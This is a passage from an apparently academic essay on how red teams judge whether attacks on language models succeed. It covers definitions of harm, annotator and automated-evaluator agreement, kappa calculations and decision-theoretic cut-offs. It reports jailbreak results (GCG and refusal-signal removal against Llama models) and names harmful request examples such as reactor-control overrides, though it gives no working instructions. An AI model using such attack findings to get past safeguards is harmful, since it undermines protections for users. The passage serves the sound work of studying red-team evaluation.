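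Holroyd also discusses Ludwig's 2016 objection that the definitions themselves contain contested terms, which need definitions in turn, and so on. Holroyd replies that removing some value judgements is worthwhile even if others remain, just as laws against theft are worthwhile even though they don't stop every burglary. This is a good reason to write conditional claims, but it doesn't show that they are value-neutral. A clause that uses the word "harm" still has the problem Ludwig described.

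Many red-team studies have no written clause to cite. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Another 18 left the definition to the evaluator model, in some cases alongside another approach. At most, these studies could begin their verdicts with something like "if harmful means whatever Llama Guard 3 flags". A verdict in that form is a good conformity claim, but few people would want to know whether it is true.

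### From a concept to a criterion

Chouldechova and colleagues use a framework from the social sciences to show where researchers choose a definition. Researchers start with a background concept such as safety, which has many meanings, some of them conflicting. They choose one meaning and state it precisely as the criterion s, which the evaluator J then approximates.

This allows for two kinds of mistake. If J returns a different answer from s, the result contains measurement error. If s is a poor version of the background concept, there is a conceptual gap, which a better evaluator won't close. The "hibiscus" criterion has no measurement error but a very large conceptual gap. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point with the number of 7s in a bicycle's serial number, which anyone can count accurately but which is useless for comparing bicycles.

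The framework helps people identify what they disagree about. Someone who says a classifier misread a refusal is alleging a measurement error, while someone who says an output breaks a silly rule is criticising s. This matches Nagel's distinction fairly well, because applying s is characterising, and defending s as an account of safety is appraising.

It fits written policies less well. If s is an expert's ruling on a company policy, s differs from the policy's text. If two experts rule differently on the same clause, the clause corresponds to two criteria, and "this output breaches clause C" is true under one and false under the other.

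### A criterion that mentions harm

Wan and colleagues' criterion is a useful test because they wrote it carefully and published it. For "high-severity" requests, which include hacking, malware, weapons and serious violence, an attack succeeds if the response gives steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For "lower-severity" requests, which include defamation, insults and fake news, the content must plausibly cause harm, which rules out obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction. Refusals, off-topic answers and responses that merely discuss the request count as failed attacks.

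The table applies this wording to the three test responses. Wan and colleagues report the annotator's label only for the sauce recipe, so the other two verdicts are what the wording seems to imply.

| Response | Verdict | Evaluative words involved | Words that are only vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla | Failure, as an obvious joke that the model says is false | "lower-severity", "harm" | "plausibly", "obvious" |
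| Sauce recipe in place of a bomb | Failure, as labelled, because it doesn't carry out the request | "high-severity" | "toward the goal" |
| Pirates demanding underwear | Probably a failure, if the story is absurd enough to be an obvious joke | "lower-severity", "harm" | "plausibly", "obvious" |

The sauce recipe is an easy case because it would fail under the rule for milder requests too, so the evaluative word "high-severity" makes no difference. The headline is nearly as easy. The pirate story is harder because the criterion doesn't specify that the harm must come from people believing the news. An evaluator who thinks a crude, threatening story could upset its readers might say that the story plausibly causes harm, and nothing in the wording shows that she is wrong.

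Dividing requests by severity is itself a value judgement. False news about a vaccine during an epidemic could kill people, while malware might only deface a website, yet the criterion treats requests for malware more strictly. The examples also leave gaps. A request for an extreme diet plan appears on neither list, so the annotator would have to decide how bad the result could be before knowing which rule to apply.

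When a clause contains a word like "harm", a conformity claim may mean that the output really is harmful, in which case the evaluator has to judge harm for herself. Or it may mean that the people who wrote the clause would count the output as harmful, which is a fact about them. Only the second meaning would satisfy Weber's reader, who may reject their view of harm but can still find out what it is. Red teams rarely say which they mean, and a grader who disagrees with the people who wrote the policy about drugs or sex could give different verdicts depending on which meaning she uses.

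Automated evaluators that receive written rules have the same problem. One prompt that Wan and colleagues tested instructs a language model to decide whether a response is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. The prompt adds that the response should be "harmful or undesirable for a public-facing LLM to output", so the model still has to make a value judgement. Another prompt instructs the model to consider whether a chatbot "skillfully avoids" political controversy, and to be as objective as possible.

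A written criterion can be hard to apply because the annotator lacks knowledge, which has nothing to do with values. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Whether the claim is plausible enough to mislead people may be a plain matter of fact, even if the annotator cannot establish it.

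### Ten questions about politics

A company's usage policy might settle more cases than a researcher's guideline, and Chouldechova and colleagues examined one such policy closely. Chu and colleagues had written 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. Ten concerned political activities, and for these they reported success rates of over 80% on two OpenAI models, despite what they called OpenAI's explicit prohibition.

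OpenAI's policy at the time probably told users not to "perform or facilitate" certain activities that may "significantly impair the safety, wellbeing, or rights of others". These included political campaigning and lobbying, and in particular generating campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests, and the answers from Meta's Llama 3, with this wording. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two.

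In the clear case, the prompt was about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages. Most of the other prompts began with "can you", which may be a question about what the model is able to do. A model that answers "yes" to "Can you generate campaign materials…?" hasn't generated any. That prompt never mentioned politics, so Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request and asked for more details. In response to another prompt, for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents, Llama 3 produced a template so bland that Chouldechova and colleagues thought it a stretch to call it persuasive. In the two cases they judged clearly not to be violations, the model asked the user for more information instead of writing anything. They noted that a second round of conversation could have changed the verdict.

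The word "facilitate" was hard to apply. When asked to help create a chatbot for political advocacy, Llama 3 gave instructions that would be useless to anyone without technical skills. Whether that counts as facilitating depends on how much help is too much. The request about undecided voters and the borderline request about personalising a campaign's outreach to individual voters both ask for advice on using AI to influence voters. Chouldechova and colleagues thought it reasonable to count such advice as facilitating for the undecided-voters request but left the question open for the outreach request. This may be because Llama 3 had refused the former and answered the latter unhelpfully. Still, the difference suggests that careful readers with the policy in front of them can find it hard to apply consistently.

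These cases are mostly evidence of ambiguity, not of hidden values. Supporters and opponents of the ban on campaigning would be equally unsure what "can you" means. "Facilitate" is different, because the obvious way to decide how much help is too much is to ask what the ban is meant to prevent and how bad that would be. The seven-in-ten figure shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how often policies are unclear, because Chouldechova and colleagues used this category to illustrate a problem, and better-written requests would have produced fewer borderline cases. OpenAI has also changed its policy several times, so a claim that an output breaches it means little without the date of the policy version used.

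### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long dealt with clauses that settle some cases and not others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. As Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle is a less clear case. Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture", an idea that Bix (1991) traces to Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. General words have to cover situations that nobody had in mind when choosing them, so whoever applies the rule has to decide some cases.

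A stricter definition can remove the uncertainty but lead to worse verdicts. In lecture notes from Pomona College, critics point out that a judge who applies a fixed definition of "vehicle" might allow helicopters to land in the park while banning large battery-powered toy cars. A red team could likewise decide that a response "facilitates" an activity if it contains at least three steps. Graders would then agree more often, but, in a milder version of the hibiscus problem, they would flag a response with three useless steps and pass one with two very useful steps.

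Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, doubted that even the core cases were settled. He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck works perfectly, so it is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. On Schauer's account, Fuller concluded that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

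The training slide that shows bank staff a fraudulent email is a similar case. If a clause forbids "text designed to trick people out of their passwords", the slide literally contains such text, so a grader who passes it is relying on the clause's purpose. She needs to understand why people object to fraud, so her verdict isn't neutral in the competence it requires, but she doesn't need to share the objection. A fraudster could work out that the slide falls outside the rule's purpose, and would have no reason to dispute the verdict. Fuller's example is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that graders can apply a policy mechanically than to the idea that a conformity claim is a finding.

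Hart replied to critics who exaggerate how uncertain rules are that a law unclear in some cases is not necessarily unclear in most, and that people generally find laws easy enough to follow. This applies to red teaming too, since many outputs are flat refusals that almost any clause would classify in the same way. It is less reassuring about the outputs that matter most. An attack that partly works tends to produce jokes, half-answers and instructions that may or may not be usable, and the wording of a clause is most likely to leave these cases undecided.

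### What annotators do with guidelines

Detailed guidelines can still make annotators much more consistent. In 2022 Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished two ways of labelling text. In the prescriptive approach, researchers write guidelines to get annotators to apply a single view. In the descriptive approach, they want each annotator's own view and expect people to differ. A descriptive label can be evaluative, since a descriptive label for hate speech records what an annotator finds hateful. In their experiment on hate speech, annotators with full guidelines agreed far more often than annotators who gave their own opinions, while a short definition didn't improve agreement.

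Prescriptive and descriptive labels can both give plain findings, the first about whether a reply meets a written standard and the second about what the labeller thinks. The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's assistant in 2022 gave descriptive labels, because the researchers let them define "harmful" for themselves. "This worker found the reply harmful" is a fact even if the worker was wrong. Problems arise when a red team collects opinions and reports them as breaches of a standard.

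Annotators may also give their own opinions when the task has a fixed structure. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied 637 people who rated the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The annotators marked whether an image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, rated how harmful it was to themselves and to others, and could add comments. An automated classifier found moral language in 24.4% of the comments but none in the instructions. Annotators described distorted faces as disturbing, although the instructions didn't mention image quality. They also judged the prompts after being told to concentrate on the images, and one wrote that "the image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

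The 24.4% figure is rough, because in a test on Reddit posts the classifier missed more than half of the moral statements of every type. Only about one rating in six came with a comment, and people may be more likely to comment when something offends them. The task also asked annotators how harmful they found each image, which invites a personal answer, so Wang and colleagues' results don't show that people would ignore a precise clause. The results do suggest that neutral wording in the instructions won't keep moral reasoning out of the labels. A red team that wants to claim that outputs conform to a clause has to ask annotators whether each output breaches it, and probably has to ask separately what they think of the output, so that they can record their objections there instead.

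## How often do people and automated evaluators reach the same verdict?

If the wording of a criterion leaves some outputs undecided, people who apply it will probably disagree about them. To find out how often this happens, researchers repeat an evaluation and compare the verdicts. They can do this in four ways:

- rerun the system, sending the same requests again and judging the new responses
- rescore the same responses, with the same evaluator and the same criterion
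- change the evaluator, but keep the responses and the criterion
- change the criterion, but keep the responses

Rerunning a test can change the verdicts because language models choose their words partly at random. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests to violate AI companies' policies. When they sent each request to Meta's Llama 2 once, 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same requests fifty times, at a setting that makes the model's wording unusually random, and counted a request as a success if any of the fifty responses succeeded. The rate rose to 83%, not far below the 88% that Chu and colleagues had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two teams' evaluators weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but most of the increase probably comes from the extra tries and extra randomness rather than from a change in anyone's view of harm. Most studies of agreement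 remove this source of variation by giving every evaluator the same saved responses.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of responses on which two evaluators give the same verdict, but it is misleading when one verdict is rare. Wan and colleagues compared a human annotator's verdicts with those of OpenAI's moderation tool on 1,040 responses from models under attack. The counts below are derived from the errors the study reports.

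| | Annotator: success | Annotator: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool: success | 13 | 45 | 58 |
| Moderation tool: failure | 35 | 947 | 982 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

They agreed on 13 + 947 = 960 responses, or 92.3%. That sounds impressive, but successes were so rare that they would have agreed on most responses even if the tool had picked its 58 at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

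κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.923, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both would label about 0.003 of the responses "success" (48/1,040 × 58/1,040) and about 0.901 "failure" (992/1,040 × 982/1,040). So pₑ is about 0.903, and kappa is 0.020/0.097, or 0.21. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Wan and colleagues also tried a toxicity classifier that flagged only three of the 1,040 responses, none of which the annotator had counted as a success. It agreed with her on 95.1% of the responses, more than the moderation tool did, but its kappa was just below zero. They left the classifier out of their comparison.

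By a common convention, a kappa above 0.6 counts as substantial agreement, though the threshold is rather arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so values from different studies aren't strictly comparable. Some studies use related measures, such as Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters, Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles rating scales, and Gwet's AC1, which works better when some verdicts are rare. All of these measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and roughly 0 for chance agreement.

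### How far people agree about harm

An early measurement, from Anthropic's 2022 exercise in which crowdworkers attacked an AI assistant, found rather low agreement. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks, from 0 to 4, on how well the attacker had made the assistant say something bad. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. They described this as "poor to fair agreement". They had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so each reviewer had to choose a criterion as well as apply it, and the figure combines disagreement over both.

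Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied the disagreement itself in *PLURIHARMS*. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100, where 0 meant something like asking about the weather in Seattle and 100 something like asking how to traffic children across borders. A language model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, graded from harmless to plainly harmful, and an algorithm chose the 150, mostly from the middle of the range. People's ratings tended to follow these grades (correlation 0.59). They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle grades. One request that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

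Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' own traits, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained only about 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

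People may have applied different standards even though these percentages are small. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given everybody's average ratings instead. So a person's own ratings predicted their other ratings better than the group average did, though this may be partly because some people prefer higher numbers. People probably disagree less in an ordinary red-team test than they did in this study, because the study favoured borderline cases and asked about requests rather than a model's replies.

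The same person may also rate similar requests differently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used the same data to compare ratings within three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

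That 100-point swing comes from one person and one pair of requests, which may not have seemed equivalent to her. Someone who knows little about reactors could take the second for a question about efficiency. Showing people exactly the same thing again is a cleaner test. In PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which somebody's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases don't show how often people change their minds about harmful outputs, because they aren't about harm and the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

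Inconsistent raters can still affect a red team's results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from the harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a red team can't easily screen them out in advance.

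### Country, experience and expertise

Li and colleagues' raters all lived in the United States, but raters' countries seem to matter too. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than a thousand records and found only eight safety datasets that gave both the demographics and the countries of their raters. They grouped the countries using a large international values survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural group helped predict their ratings even after controlling for age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. The effect was small, reducing the unexplained differences between raters by about 5% on average.

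A small average effect can still matter for particular outputs. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. For about 10% of the items in most of the datasets, it was more likely than not that a majority in exactly one quadrant would call the item unsafe. This fell to about 3% when the researchers required stronger evidence. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries thought an online comment expressing disgust with the Roman Catholic Church was harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. With so few raters per item, some of these splits are probably due to chance. The researchers also tried using language models to predict each quadrant's verdict in place of the missing raters, but found them unreliable.

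Experts can disagree even after training on the same scale. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of each score on a five-point scale and a 90-minute practice session. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities they rated, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the responses, so it is low whenever the responses are all of similar quality. In that respect it overstates the disagreement, since the psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their average by only about half a point. They disagreed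 more about responses to suicidal thoughts and hallucinations than about responses to ADHD.

Their scores for "boundaries", or how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limitations, show a different kind of disagreement. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. This disagreement is too regular to be carelessness. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that for a high score, the chatbot had to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

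Jafari and colleagues call this an "irreducible normative conflict", and the psychiatrists do seem to disagree about what a chatbot should do for someone in distress. But each could probably have applied the other's rule easily, and they would have agreed almost perfectly under a rubric based only on whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI. They would then have argued about whether that was the right criterion.

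Agreement also varies with the type of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, the average kappa for whether a response was harmful was only 0.31. It was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. When rating the requests, annotators gave their highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to their own experience of disability. They may have noticed things that others missed, or minded them more.

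Other red teams report much better agreement. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports kappa values from 0.64 to 1.00 for annotators judging responses in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In each language, annotators disagreed in fewer than 5% of cases about whether the response was harmful. The paper attributes this to clear guidelines. The perfect scores for identifying refusals are weaker evidence of agreement, because software flagged the refusals before people checked them.

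The choice of outputs can raise or lower agreement even when the people and their instructions stay the same. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.55 on requests chosen because a strong classifier had misclassified them. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses from several models, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69 for one of Mistral's models but 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Figures for agreement about harm are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people were judging.

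### Eight evaluators and the same 1,040 responses

Switching from one automated evaluator to another often changes the criterion too, because each has a standard built in. Researchers seldom write that standard themselves. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had their own definition of harm, and 23 borrowed one from earlier work. Just over half of the papers used a ready-made classifier, nearly half used a prompted language model, 14 used lists of refusal phrases, and 13 used human annotators. Many combined several of these methods.

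Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice matters. They used the GCG attack on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, with all 520 AdvBench requests for each model. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 responses under the study's written criterion, which is stricter about dangerous requests than about milder ones. They also ran eight evaluators on the same responses, including GPT-4o with four different prompts, each counted as a separate evaluator.

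| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | .69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | .79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | .65 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | .21 |
| GPT-4o, score, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | .65 |
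| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | .76 |
| GPT-4o, score, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | .71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | .81 |

The success rates that the eight evaluators reported ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and their kappa with the annotator ranged from .21 to .81. They were unanimous about 89% of the responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. Most of these were presumably plain refusals. But the evaluators disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator counted as successful, the kind a red team most wants to know about.

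Two evaluators can flag the same share of responses as harmful and still disagree about which ones. When GPT-4o was asked for a score without being given criteria, it flagged 48 responses, as many as the annotator did, but only two-thirds of them were responses she had also flagged.

The list of refusal phrases had a kappa of .69, higher than the HarmBench classifier's and close to that of a GPT-4o prompt with stated criteria. This is some evidence that an evaluator can often reach the right verdict without understanding why anyone objects to harm, at least when most responses either refuse or plainly comply. However, 27 of the 68 responses that the list counted as successes were false alarms.

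The choice of evaluator could also change which model looked weaker. The annotator found little difference between the two models, and six of the eight evaluators put them within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate, and that difference was significant.

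The two evaluators made different kinds of errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, 14 of which were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool, which receives only the response, flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses that the annotator had passed. Of these, 32 contained refusal phrases, and most were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool apparently misclassified refusals that mentioned a bomb as dangerous.

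Larger differences between attacks appeared regardless of the evaluator. Removing a model's internal refusal signal worked far better than GCG according to all eight evaluators, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

Wan and colleagues used only one set of English requests, two fairly old models, and GPT-4o for every prompt. They ran GCG for fewer steps than its inventors did, which may help explain the low success rates, and they left the list of harm categories out of the prompt for Llama Guard 3. The four GPT-4o prompts also differ in too many ways to show that stating criteria improves agreement. The most important limitation is that a single annotator supplied all the human labels, so a low kappa may mean only that an evaluator used a different criterion from hers. Wan and colleagues therefore treat her labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth.

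### When the errors differ between systems

Even if everybody accepted the same criterion, errors in applying it could make one system look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this. Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that meet the criterion. The evaluator's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of those responses that it flags. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of the other responses that it flags by mistake. Every response that it flags belongs to one of these two groups, so on average the attack success rate will be:

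E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the evaluator judges about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the reported success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply that the evaluator has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. If each system gives 1,000 responses, 500 of them harmful, the evaluator flags 380 harmful and 80 harmless responses from the first system, for a total of 460. It flags 450 harmful and 150 harmless responses from the second, for a total of 600. The second system looks much less safe because the evaluator flags its responses more often, whether or not they are harmful.

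False alarms matter even more when successful attacks are rare, as they usually are with well-defended models. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 5%, the first system would score 0.76 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.95 = 0.19 and the second would score 0.33. Both scores are several times the true rate and consist mostly of false alarms.

Wan and colleagues' results include a real case of an evaluator making more errors on one model than on another. Their counts imply that OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 11 of the 498 Llama 2 responses that the annotator had passed, or about 2%, but 34 of the 494 Llama 3 responses, or about 7%. It also caught slightly fewer of the Llama 3 responses that the annotator had flagged, so its higher flagging rate for Llama 3 came entirely from false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues mention another case, in which researchers noticed that two evaluators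 often mistook a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

A red team that knows the error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. But to estimate the error rates, the team needs a sample of correct verdicts for each system, and it can't tell which verdicts are correct without a criterion. If people dispute the criterion, the correction gives a different true rate for each version of it. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against relying on published figures for evaluators' accuracy because studies rarely define exactly what counts as a success.

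### Why evaluators disagree

Some disagreements come from ignorance of the facts. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge instructions for making methamphetamine. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said that only professionals could assess whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 practitioners in that study had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

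An evaluator may also have all the information it needs and still make a mistake. The clearest example is the moderation tool's verdicts on refusals that mention bombs. People make such mistakes too. One PRISM participant gave a score of 47 and later a score of 1 to a chatbot response that only repeated the user's message, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

Verdicts also differ because people use different criteria. The practitioners were often unsure what counted as a successful attack. Some wondered whether inaccurate or fictional bomb instructions should count because the model had tried to help, or whether only working instructions should. Others had trouble classifying responses that began with a refusal and then complied. One removed 100 copyright requests from a standard test set because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. People who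 answer such questions differently can agree on what a response contains and still reach different verdicts.

Finally, people may disagree because they have different values. The raters who were divided over the comment about the Catholic Church presumably understood what it said, but some thought contempt for a church was harmful and others didn't. Values also affect what red teams test. One practitioner concentrated on requests for help with illegal activities because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious.

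Real disagreements often mix questions about facts, criteria and values. Another practitioner couldn't decide whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. What each law says is a question of fact. Whether "harmful" should include everything illegal is a question about the criterion, and whether adults should be free to smoke cannabis is a question about values.

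A red team can partly separate these sources. It can give two evaluators the same expert advice, ask them to recheck their verdicts, and then ask each to apply the other's criterion. If they then agree on what both criteria imply about the output, any remaining disagreement is about which criterion to use. That is often a disagreement about values, but it can also be factual. Two people who care equally about preventing overdoses might disagree about whether a strict rule against drug advice prevents more overdoses than a lenient one, and neither may be able to answer that question.

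### Agreement and fact

The evidence doesn't support using agreement to test whether verdicts are factual. Such a test assumes that people agree about facts and disagree about values. For *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models in five languages, two native speakers of each language judged a sample of 250 responses. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.70 on whether the model had refused and 0.78 on whether its response was safe. They agreed slightly less about refusal, even though it seems a plainer matter of fact than safety. The figure for safety also depended on how the researchers counted the labels. It was 0.65 when they kept "controversial" as a separate label and 0.78 when they merged it with "unsafe", though the annotators' judgements were the same in both cases.

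A verdict of harm is partly a forecast, and people often disagree about forecasts because the facts are hard to discover. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Whether a patient will attempt suicide is still a matter of fact. If psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot's reply makes an attempt more likely, at least one of them is probably factually wrong.

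Agreement is just as weak a sign that a verdict is factual, because people can share values as easily as beliefs. Hardly anybody would give a low harm rating to a request for help with trafficking children, and that reflects people's strong condemnation of trafficking as well as their knowledge of it. A clear guideline also produces agreement, whatever values went into it. If a guideline told annotators to flag responses containing the word "hibiscus", they could all agree on which ones to flag.

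A team can create agreement through its choice of raters. All eight raters from secular countries judged the comment about the Catholic Church harmless, and all five from traditional countries judged it harmful, so a team that had asked only one of these groups would have recorded a unanimous verdict.

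## Do values enter through cut-offs and the choice of tests?

Suppose an output counted as harmful if and only if somebody who read it was physically hurt as a result. "Harmful" would then be a purely descriptive word, and people with opposite values could in principle agree on every verdict. But a red team would still have to decide how sure to be before calling an output harmful, which requests to send and how many times to send them. Its verdicts would be fully value-neutral only if it could make these decisions without value judgements. Some philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that deciding how sure to be requires a value judgement.

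### Drugs and belt buckles

The best-known version of their argument is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but they never verify one completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want a lot of evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin, but less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

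Rudner thought the older arguments for the same conclusion were too weak. One was that scientists choose which problems to study. Defenders of value-free science replied that this choice comes before the science starts, but they couldn't say the same about accepting a hypothesis.

An evaluator who judges an output harmful also accepts a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. If a model describes a way to make a bomb and she isn't sure it would work, she has to decide how sure she must be before calling the output harmful.

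### Deriving the cut-off

Decision theory can express Rudner's point as a formula. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) uses the standard rule that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. His example is someone deciding whether the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on.

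Let p be the probability that an output is harmful. If the evaluator passes the output, she risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × c(miss). If she flags it, she risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × c(false alarm). Correct verdicts count as costing nothing. She should flag the output when passing it has the higher expected cost:

p × c(miss) > (1 − p) × c(false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the cut-off:

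p > c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose there are 100 outputs, each with a 20% chance of being harmful. Flagging them all would produce about 80 false alarms, and passing them all would produce about 20 misses. If the two errors are equally bad, it is better to pass them all. If a miss is nine times as bad, 20 misses are as bad as 180 false alarms, so it is better to flag them all. Two red teams could therefore agree on every probability and still give opposite verdicts on all 100 outputs, because they weigh misses differently.

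A team that never discusses how bad misses are relative to false alarms still acts as if it had decided. For example, flagging whatever is more likely than not to be harmful treats the two errors as equally bad. Anthropic's "deliberately conservative" grading presumably reflects a view that misses are worse. Institutions often treat one kind of error as worse than the other. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

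### Why not just report the probability?

Jeffrey thought that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis can't serve both. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. If the scientist tells them how probable the hypothesis is, each can weigh how bad a mistake would be for themselves.

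A red team could follow this advice by publishing the probabilities behind its verdicts. A company that runs a homework app for children and one that runs a tool for chemists could then set their own cut-offs. Publishing probabilities works especially well when the team only wants to estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs, because it can average them. For example, if 900 of a model's 1,000 responses are certainly harmless and the other 100 each have a 20% chance of being harmful, the estimated rate is 2%.

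| Method | Responses flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 50% (equal costs) | 0 | 0% |
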